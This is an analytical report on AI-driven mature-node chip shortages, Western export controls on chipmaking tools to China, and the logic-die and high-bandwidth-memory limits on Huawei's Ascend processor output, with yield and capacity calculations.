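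In November 2026 Zhao forecast a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, and described this as the prevailing view in the industry. Global Times reports that he expects the supply of AI-related memory to be roughly in balance after that, while processors and their supporting chips may remain scarce. *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry that competes with SMIC, also expects mature-node capacity to stay short through 2027. Both forecasts come from foundries, which benefit in negotiations over next year's prices when customers expect a shortage. Chip designers' forecasts are better evidence because designers pay the higher prices. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) found that they too generally expect the squeeze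 to last longer than the one that followed the pandemic.

### Could a shortage delay AI data centres?

A power switch costs very little compared with an AI processor, but a server cannot ship if one is missing. The price difference also protects AI buyers, because they can pay far more for scarce parts than makers of televisions or office computers can.

Suppliers have served AI customers first. TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) expected the wait for power-management chips for ordinary servers to lengthen from 21–26 weeks to 35–40 weeks. The wait for board-management controllers had already grown from 11–16 weeks to 21–26. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in total server shipments in 2026 from nearly 20% to about 13%, but still expected AI server shipments to grow by about 28%. It said AI servers might be delayed because Meta and Amazon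 need time to test processors of their own design.

Even for ordinary servers, power chips arrived sooner than circuit boards and central processors, which took nearly a year. Faster delivery of power chips alone would not have completed those machines. AI data centres also use ordinary servers, for storage and for preparing data, so the delays affect them too. In China, high-bandwidth memory limits the output of AI processors more than logic chips do, according to Tom's Hardware.

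Paying more helps less when a particular part suddenly becomes unavailable, as carmakers learned in 2025 when supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia were disrupted. A buyer can outbid others for a part still in production, but a replacement has to pass tests before a server maker can use it. Whether AI data centres outside China face this risk depends on how many of their chips come from Chinese fabs.

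### Reliance on Chinese foundries

There is no public figure for the Chinese-made share of chips in American or European data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security survey described earlier included technology hardware as one of six industries, but did not report on data centres separately. Of the surveyed companies that use chips in their products, 44% could not tell whether those products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. A server maker typically knows which company sold it a power chip, but may not know which foundry made the wafer.

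The survey also covered 22 companies that supply chips in the United States, and those findings are more relevant to the parts in AI servers. Analogue chips, which include most power-management parts, made up 58% of what these suppliers had manufactured at Chinese-owned foundries, though they account for only 20% of revenue among all chip companies operating in the United States. The suppliers also used Chinese foundries disproportionately for optical chips and for simple parts such as power switches.

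The suppliers knew of no other available foundry for 31% of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them. Chips from Chinese-owned foundries made up less than 2% of the surveyed companies' total chip sales, so those without an alternative came to roughly 0.6% of sales. The dependence found in the survey is therefore narrow, and it is concentrated in the kinds of chip that AI servers use. The survey does not establish that any of the chips without an alternative go into AI servers, and BIS collected the data in 2024, before the shortage.

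SMIC's more recent sales show little sign of growing direct dependence. Its extra AI demand came particularly from customers in China, according to AnySilicon. American customers' share of its revenue fell from 12.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.2% a year later, and their purchases fell from about $285 million to $247 million during an AI boom. Some buyers are deliberately leaving Chinese suppliers. *AI server VRM shifts drive power shortages* (Liu, 2026) reports that people in the industry count this among the causes of the shortage elsewhere.

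An indirect dependence on Chinese foundries is easier to infer. Taiwanese foundries have been moving capacity from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, and customers for the displaced products have turned to Chinese foundries, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). Chinese foundries also account for nearly 70% of the expansion in 12-inch mature-node capacity. If they stopped taking foreign orders, makers of televisions and phones would have to compete for the Taiwanese lines that now supply AI servers. Prices would rise, though AI companies would probably still outbid the television and phone makers.

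Server makers can reduce their exposure by approving several suppliers for each part or by redesigning the board, but both take time. TrendForce estimates that a new chip design typically needs almost a year to reach mass production. SMIC says that it typically takes about 16 months from building a line to a customer approving its products. Parts for 48-volt supplies are harder to replace because they must tolerate 80 to 100 volts and pass long reliability tests, and few suppliers qualify. Many low-volume designs also cannot move quickly from 8-inch to 12-inch lines, according to Dolphin Research's notes. Because the parts are small and cheap, a company could hold a year's supply, which would cover much of the time needed to approve a substitute.

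AI companies are already redesigning their power systems for other reasons. In 2025, Nvidia introduced a design that distributes power at 800 volts, which reduces the current in the rack and removes some conversion steps. Zahner and colleagues expect a single converter to replace the two that now take 48 volts down to the processor's voltage. These changes would reduce demand for some of today's parts but require new high-voltage ones. The processor would still need more than a thousand amperes from switches beside or beneath it.

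## Controls on chipmaking tools and the exemption for older production lines

Chinese foundries could expand quickly because they could still buy most of their machines abroad. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on the CCP, five companies sell 80% to 85% of the world's chipmaking tools. They are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Between 2022 and 2024, the three countries' governments restricted sales to China, but mainly to fabs making advanced-node chips. A Chinese company equipping a 28 nm fab could still buy most of the tools it needed.

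### The US rules and their thresholds

SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but on lenient terms. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to license applications for tools "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below, and considered all others case by case.

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send US-controlled items to any advanced fab in China, including those not on the Entity List. BIS would review applications for Chinese-owned fabs with a presumption of denial and decide case by case for fabs owned by multinational companies, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A further restriction, described in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect five days later and required Americans to have a licence to support advanced production in China, including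 by servicing machines already in a fab.

The threshold at which a fab counts as advanced depends on the type of chip it makes. BIS has left the logic and NAND thresholds broadly unchanged but has revised the DRAM threshold twice.

| Type of chip | A fab is advanced if it makes |
|---|---|
| Logic | Chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat |
| NAND (long-term storage) | Chips with 128 or more layers |
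| DRAM (working memory), from October 2022 | Chips with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines) of 18 nm or less |
| DRAM, from December 2024 | Chips with memory cells under 0.0019 square micrometres, or over 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| DRAM, from January 2025 | Chips with cells under 0.0026 square micrometres, over 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or over 3,000 vertical connections through the chip |

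BIS aimed the DRAM changes at high-bandwidth memory. Its slide presentation *Updates on Semiconductor Controls* shows that the December 2024 limits corresponded to the HBM3 generation. A month later, BIS tightened them to cover fabs that could make the older HBM2.

The exemption for older production lines mainly helps makers of logic, analogue and power chips. Most of the world's logic capacity is at nodes above 16/14 nm, which stay profitable for many years. Memory makers, by contrast, keep upgrading their fabs, and the House Select Committee on the CCP finds that the DRAM and NAND thresholds therefore cover most memory production in China.

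In October 2023 BIS added more types of tool to the control list, effective 17 November, as Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes. A foreign-made product containing American parts ordinarily comes under US rules only if those parts exceed a set share of its value. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) reduced that share to zero for certain lithography machines, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US rules.

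In April 2024 BIS clarified that a supplier needs a licence to export parts that will end up in Chinese-made chipmaking tools (*Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access*, 2024). In December it added controls on 24 types of tool and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Sixteen organisations, including several SMIC affiliates, received the footnote 5 designation, which extends US controls to foreign-made tools. Covington notes that the December rule also covers software that makes certain DUV machines more productive, and technology that raises their hourly output by more than 1%. A fab can use either to produce more with machines it already owns.

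### Dutch and Japanese licensing

The exemption for allied exporters in the December 2024 rule covers 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Israel. Japan introduced its own controls on advanced chipmaking tools in July 2023, and the Dutch government restricted ASML's best DUV machines later that year. Both governments' controls on the most advanced tools apply to all of China, much as the American ones do, but their restrictions on particular buyers are narrower. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore sell many tools to companies on the US Entity List without an American licence.

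The limits on lithography depend on the model.

| ASML machines | Finest node they can help make | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 5 nm and below | Dutch ban since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i (DUV immersion) | 5 nm, in some cases 3 nm | Restricted for all buyers since late 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i (DUV immersion) | 7 nm | Restricted for advanced fabs, available to others |

Yields near these technical limits are poor. ASML told the House committee that making 3 to 5 nm chips with its DUV machines would also require advanced etching and deposition tools, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

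The United States initially required export licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models but did not stop sales to older fabs.

### Why older production stayed open

Exporters need a licence to sell more than three dozen types of tool to any buyer in China, because BIS judged these tools useful almost exclusively for advanced-node chips. Chipmakers need many other tools for both old and new processes. These "node-agnostic" tools include the NXT:1980i and many machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. The rules for them depend on who is buying and what the fab makes.

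Suppose a Chinese foundry that is not on the Entity List orders etching machines from an American supplier. The supplier needs no licence if it knows that the fab makes only 28 nm chips. It needs one if it knows that the machines will make chips but doesn't know at which node. A signed statement from the customer is useful evidence but not conclusive, and BIS warns suppliers that deliberately avoiding the facts is itself a violation.

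The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it designed the controls to avoid significant harm to commercial supply chains, and it called this a "scalpel approach". A ban on every machine that could help make an advanced-node chip would have covered much of the equipment in an ordinary car-chip fab. Industry comments on the 2022 rule show how hard the approach was to apply. One commenter pointed out that a control on machines for depositing thin cobalt layers also covered equipment that fabs had used at 65 nm for more than a decade, and BIS dropped that control. Another objected that tools for tungsten had been in use at 90 nm and above for over twenty years, and BIS narrowed the wording.

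The toolmakers also stood to lose a lot of revenue. In 2024 China provided up to 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). A December 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times argues that this income helps pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of their Chinese rivals.

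The House committee doubts that toolmakers need Chinese sales. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said in November 2022 that if China were shut out, the fabs "would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar point. Both were talking about long-run demand, but over the next two years Chinese orders helped toolmakers through a slump. Some told the committee that shipping delayed Chinese orders made up for the revenue they lost when customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023.

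The need for allied consent also limited the controls, because no American company makes machines that compete with ASML's main products. One commenter told BIS that allies were very unlikely ever to restrict the production of ordinary chipmaking tools in China. BIS replied only that it prioritizes coordinating with other governments. Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule against Dutch and Japanese companies, as the committee recommends, but it exempted them and negotiated instead.

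### How Chinese chipmakers used the exemption

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, which was 39% of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. Their spending was up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022.

Lithography shows the change most clearly. Hindustan Times puts China's share of ASML's equipment sales at about 15% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. The committee's figure of 36% for 2024 is a share of all revenue, including servicing. China's share of the number of machines sold was much higher, at 59%, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost far more. For immersion machines alone, China's share rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

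Chinese buyers also switched models as the rules changed. Their orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024, while their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The 1980i is a normal machine for a 28 nm fab, and SMIC and others were building such fabs, so the increase alone is not evidence of evasion. But Chinese companies were also acquiring a large stock of machines that can make 7 nm chips.

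Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. The estimate probably counts only immersion machines, because ASML sold 418 lithography systems worldwide in 2024, and China's 59% share would be about 247 in that year alone.

China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. That share also falls when sales to other countries grow, so Chinese purchases did not necessarily halve.

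### Evidence of diversion

The exemption depends on tools staying in the fabs that bought them. In comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent warned that Chinese foundries might resell machines, or a whole production line, to a company making military products. BIS acknowledged the concern and replied that such transfers already needed a licence, and that toolmakers typically have staff in the fab who help run the machines.

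Even if the tools stay in place, wafers could also move between connected fab buildings, going through most of their steps in the older building and having their finest layers made in the other. Since December 2024, BIS has told suppliers to treat a building connected to an advanced fab as part of that fab, unless BIS advises otherwise.

The House Select Committee on the CCP had access to the toolmakers' sales data, but its report does not document any tool or wafer moving from a mature line to an advanced one. It says that Chinese companies "could be diverting" NXT:1980i machines. The committee did not look for illegal conduct and does not accuse any toolmaker of it. Each toolmaker said that it complied with the rules or had adequate procedures to comply. SMIC's 7 nm chips do not prove diversion either, because SMIC could have made them with machines it bought before the restrictions began.

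There is better evidence that orders shifted from one buyer to another. Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already on a US restriction list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, so much of the increase came from buyers that the government had not yet listed. Two of the newer fab companies, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, belong to an arm of the Shenzhen city government and have links to Huawei. They were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and BIS listed them only in December 2024.

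The committee suggests that such companies were taking over the role of fabs that BIS had already listed. Some of the growth may have occurred because a new fab buys most of its equipment at the start. In either case, BIS acted after the machines had arrived.

Much equipment also went openly to companies that were already restricted. In 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion worth, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and the three American toolmakers together $786 million. The total of about $5 billion was 13% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue. Some of these sales needed no licence, because the committee's count of restricted companies also includes those on US investment and military lists. According to the report, the American companies' sales to such customers had fallen by 56% since 2022, although one of its footnotes gives a 16% rise. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled.

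American licensing was fairly generous. One toolmaker made 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and had either returned or not yet decided the other 64. Another toolmaker won approval for 39 of 66 applications, with five refusals. The committee thinks these licences were very likely not for advanced tools, which would fit the terms of SMIC's 2020 listing.

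### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes logic chips there. All three had validated end-user status, which let American suppliers ship approved items to their fabs without applying each time. In 2025 the US government withdrew the status from all three, effective 31 December.

TSMC's Nanjing fab makes chips at 12, 16 and 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs*. The 12 and 16 nm processes make it an advanced fab under US rules. If the 28 nm line is in the same building, its tools need licences as well. A Chinese-owned fab making only 28 nm chips could buy many of the same tools without a licence, if its owner was not on the Entity List. TSMC's older fab in Shanghai, which makes chips at 150 nm and above, was unaffected.

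Tom's Hardware expected BIS to review the new applications with a presumption of denial, although the 2022 rule provided for case-by-case review of multinational companies' applications. It said that if output at Nanjing fell, Chinese customers would have to move orders to SMIC and Hua Hong.

The outcome was milder. BIS had announced that it would license companies to run existing fabs but not to expand or upgrade them. At the end of 2025 the US government granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, and TSMC received one for Nanjing. The licences let suppliers keep shipping without applying separately for each order. The fabs now depend on yearly renewal, which gives Washington more influence over them and makes long-term investment riskier.

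### What the controls stopped

The ban on EUV sales, which began about three years before the US rule of October 2022, has had the largest effect. The 2023 Dutch restrictions ended orders for the newest DUV models. The House committee wants much tighter rules, but it credits the existing ones with limiting the growth of China's advanced logic capacity. This finding is somewhat more credible because it weakens the committee's own case for a wider ban.

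Chinese chipmakers can still make advanced-node chips on older DUV machines, but doing so is expensive. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, a fab has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. Each wafer also takes more machine time because the finest layers need repeated exposures.

Controls on servicing have had a more limited effect. American engineers cannot maintain tools in advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, to SiEn, another listed fab company, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee reviewed. But ASML can still supply many parts and repairs from the Netherlands, and has been upgrading a repair centre in Beijing.

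Legal sales of older immersion lithography machines were a larger gap in the controls than any proven diversion. Chinese companies bought hundreds of these machines, many of which can make either 28 nm or 7 nm chips. The US Congress is now considering a ban on further sales, but it would not remove the machines already sold.

Closing this gap in 2022 would probably have made it harder for China to expand its output of AI processors, but it would also have slowed the growth of mature-node capacity. When Taiwanese foundries turned to power chips for AI servers in 2026, Chinese fabs took on some of the work the foundries gave up. Without those fabs, the shortage of mature-node chips outside China would have been worse.

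## Huawei's Ascend processors: making AI chips without the newest tools

Huawei designs the Ascend, which outsells every other Chinese AI processor. SMIC makes the main dies for the newest Ascends with DUV immersion machines, the same type of tool that prints 28 nm chips. Chinese buyers want far more AI processors than Huawei is expected to ship in 2026. People familiar with its plans expect about 1.5 million, twice as many as in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UDN.

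### Printing 7 nm-class chips with DUV light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer, and the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the light-sensitive coating and the angle of the light. In a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and about 0.28 is realistic in a working fab. With 193 nm light, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm, which means one line every 80 nm. For a standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, the same k1 gives a half-pitch of about 11 nm.

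SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, has some layers that one DUV exposure can print and others that it cannot. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut through a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and measured its structures. In several middle layers of wiring, the lines repeat every 80 to 82 nm, right at the limit. In two lower layers they repeat every 38 and 40 nm, and in the lowest every 32.5 nm. SMIC makes these finer layers with multiple patterning, which builds one layer from several rounds of processing. A common form of double patterning has four steps:

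1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 80 nm apart.
2. Another machine coats the wafer with a thin, even film, which covers the top and both sides of each line.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. A further etch removes the temporary lines. Two strips of film remain for each one, so there is now a strip every 40 nm.

The strips then act as a stencil for etching the layer below. Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 with the strips in place of the temporary lines, which halves the spacing again, to 20 nm in principle. SMIC uses spacing well above that. Ahmad and Wagner infer that it starts with lines 128 nm apart to make transistor fins every 32 nm.

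This method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them where the circuit has gaps. Each of these exposures requires its own mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and more time on a lithography machine, and each extra round of film takes up time on coating, etching and inspection tools. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to packaged processor, compared with about three months for chips on similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

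Extra steps also lower the yield. The patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres, and a misplaced cut can sever the wrong wire. Even small losses compound. If 50 extra steps each ruined 0.5% of the dies, for example, only 78% would survive.

### Is N+3 a 7 nm or a 5 nm process?

Measurements place SMIC's N+3 process in the 7 nm class, although SMIC has not said which generation it belongs to and some observers guessed 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. They estimate about 138 million for SMIC's next process, N+4, which is about a fifth more than N+3 and would match TSMC's 5 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reached the same conclusion about N+3 from its own examination of the Kirin 9030 phone chip.

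The case for a higher ranking relies mainly on the 32.5 nm spacing of the lowest wires, which is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. But those wires only make connections inside small blocks of circuitry, and the wires that link the blocks are no closer together than on N6. SMIC also reached the same density at a higher cost, because it needed quadruple patterning where TSMC needed only double.

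Chips with similar transistor density can perform differently. The fastest core in Huawei's phone chip draws 4.5 watts, but Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work while drawing only one watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design, and Apple also uses newer TSMC processes.

### From wafers to working processors

AI processors suffer more from low yields than phone chips do, because their dies are much larger. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

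dies per wafer ≈ π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 660 mm² die, the formula gives 107 − 26 = 81 candidate dies. About 32 of them would work at the 40% yield that industry insiders gave Hindustan Times, compared with about 65 at the usual 80%. These numbers are illustrative, since the 40% is a general figure for advanced chips made with older tools and may not apply to a die of this size.

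Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm², according to the research group Epoch AI. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of a production line's 137 mm² phone dies worked, only 12% of its 800 mm² dies would.

The same calculation gives yields of about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. One wafer would then provide enough working dies for about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working processors from each wafer, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC, while many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Smaller dies also hold less computing circuitry, so each 950 is weaker than it could have been. Real yields may be better than this model implies, since designers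 can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

Huawei reportedly plans to make about 750,000 Ascend 950 processors in 2026. Each has two main dies, so Huawei needs 1.5 million working dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies, including any defective ones.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers needed | Share of 360,000 wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 52,000 | 15% |
| 40% | 57 | 26,000 | 7% |
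| 80% | 115 | 13,000 | 4% |

The last column uses the Wall Street Journal's figure of about 30,000 wafers a month for China's advanced capacity in 2025. If a fifth of the processors failed during packaging, Huawei would need a quarter more wafers in each case. Even at a poor yield, meeting the whole target would use a modest share of China's advanced capacity.

### How much advanced capacity China has

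Estimates of that capacity vary by more than a factor of two. Besides the Wall Street Journal's estimate, figures appear in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* and in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes a target reported by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

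| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month, 2025 or latest | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, in UDN | China's advanced wafers | About 30,000 | Over 500,000 by 2030 (goal) |
| KrASIA | China's "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000 | 100,000 within one to two years, and 500,000 more by 2030 (goals) |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at year-end | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
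| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |
| CSIS, in Wccftech | SMIC, 7 nm | 50,000 at year-end (target) | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Tom's Hardware range includes 22 nm lines that cannot make an Ascend, and the CSIS figure was a target. Patel and colleagues give SMIC's capacity at the end of the year, after months of expansion, which would exceed the 2025 average. These differences barely affect the wafer calculation. Even at 20,000 wafers a month and a 40% yield, 750,000 Ascend 950s would need only about 11% of a year's output.

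Reaching 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 would require advanced capacity to grow about 76% a year for five years. SMIC's total capacity across all nodes in mid-2026 was 1.1 million 8-inch equivalents a month, or roughly 490,000 12-inch wafers. The goal is therefore to build about as much advanced capacity as SMIC now has in total, without EUV machines.

The Chinese government is trying to spread production among more companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that it directed SMIC to license N+3 and the older N+2 process to the Hua Hong group. But in August 2026, SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce 7 nm logic, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Huawei is also adding two factories of its own.

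Ascends compete with other products for SMIC's advanced lines. According to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, Huawei has shipped over 100 million devices with Kirin processors since August 2023, or about 2.6 million a month. If all those processors were 137 mm² dies with a 70% yield, they would have used about 8,000 wafers a month, nearly four times as many as the Ascend 950 target needs at a 40% yield. Patel and colleagues said in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips were better business. Other AI chip designers are also queuing for these lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Cambricon, one of Huawei's main rivals, had a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

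Production takes eight months, which adds a further delay. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would not become a finished Ascend until January 2027, so most of the capacity added during 2026 will not increase that year's shipments.

### Memory as the second limit

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) contains several DRAM dies joined by vertical wires through the silicon. Thousands of fine connections in the interposer link the stack to the processor. An ordinary circuit board has room for far fewer connections, so it carries much less data per second.

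AI models need fast memory mostly when they generate text, because the processor must repeatedly read the model's parameters. V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. At one byte each, reading them takes 23 milliseconds at 1.6 terabytes per second and 9 milliseconds at 4 terabytes per second. Operators shorten this time by dividing the model among many processors and serving many users with each reading, but faster memory still reduces it proportionally.

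On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI processors use, with full compliance required by 31 December. The foreign direct product rule extends the ban to memory from South Korea. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those two dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

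CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely domestic replacement. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. It earned this from ordinary DRAM, which was in short supply worldwide. CXMT can use these profits to buy HBM equipment, but switching is expensive because it could sell every wafer it diverts to HBM as ordinary memory instead, and its gross margin on its main business was about 85% in the first half of the year.

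CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, to several Chinese chip designers, but it has not fully qualified the process for mass production. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026 anyway, because Chinese AI chip companies could not get enough memory elsewhere.

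Stacking dies magnifies small weaknesses in manufacturing. If a stack of eight dies fails whenever any one layer fails, a 70% yield requires each layer to succeed about 96% of the time. At 84% per layer, the yield falls to 25%.

Huawei has also designed its own memory for the two versions of the Ascend 950. Memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second on the 950PR, which is for processing users' prompts, and 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT, which is for training models and generating text. Huawei has not disclosed who makes this memory, although Tom's Hardware earlier named CXMT as its partner. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR's memory as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, because its bandwidth is half that of the 910C and the memory modules in a purported photograph sit too far from the processor dies for HBM. Epoch AI's reading would explain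 how Huawei could plan to make 750,000 units of the 950PR during an HBM shortage.

### Output is set by the scarcest part

A 950DT needs two logic dies, four HBM stacks in its 96-gigabyte version, and a place on a packaging line. The number that Huawei can make is therefore:

processors = the smallest of (working logic dies ÷ 2), (usable HBM stacks ÷ 4) and (packaging capacity)

Suppose SMIC supplies 1.5 million working dies, memory makers supply 1.28 million stacks, and packaging plants can handle 500,000 processors. The dies are enough for 750,000 processors but the memory is enough for only 320,000, so Huawei can make 320,000. Doubling SMIC's yield would not increase output, but doubling the memory supply would raise it to 500,000, the limit of the packaging plants.

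No one has published a reliable figure for Ascend packaging capacity. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of China, which has large and experienced packaging companies, and identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit. It estimates 1.5 million processors for 2026 by adding up the possible sources of this memory.

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
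| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figure of 240,000 looks optimistic. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems. The smuggling estimate is speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the amounts are inferred from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

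In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The forecast of 1.5 million is consistent with that prediction if the 950PR does not use HBM, because half of those processors are 950PRs and only the other 750,000 or so would need it. In that case, Huawei would have worked around the shortage by designing a processor for work that can tolerate slower memory.

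### Checking the output estimates

Estimates for 2025 are close, with Patel and colleagues forecasting 805,000 Ascends and Epoch AI later putting output at 800,000. For 2026, some figures count dies and others count processors. In September 2025 Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That is enough for 800,000 processors at two dies each. The Japan Times reported that the plan included 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use 1.2 million of the dies. The later figure of 1.5 million processors is nearly twice the 800,000 in the September plan.

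Huawei's revenue forecast and prices suggest that the figure of 1.5 million units may be too high. Earlier in 2026 the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors for the year, or $8,000 per unit if it sold 1.5 million. By September it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cheaper models, processors that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business and later price rises could explain much of the difference.

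### Comparing Chinese and American compute

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that China's AI compute in 2025 was 14% of the US level, according to UDN. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's figure covers only two companies' production in one year, while Bernstein's compares whole countries, and China also has processors from Nvidia and other Chinese designers.

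Epoch AI converts each processor into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, by dividing its peak speed by that of an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many processors, and they are on average six to seven times as powerful, so its total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei's share is only 6%.

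The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's processors depends on which chips are compared and on what measure. The Wall Street Journal puts Nvidia's best at about four times Huawei's best. Epoch AI calculates a ratio of 6.75 between Nvidia's B300 and the Ascend 950 at FP4, a four-bit number format suited to fast, low-precision work. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, at 8 terabytes per second for the B300 and 4 for the 950DT.

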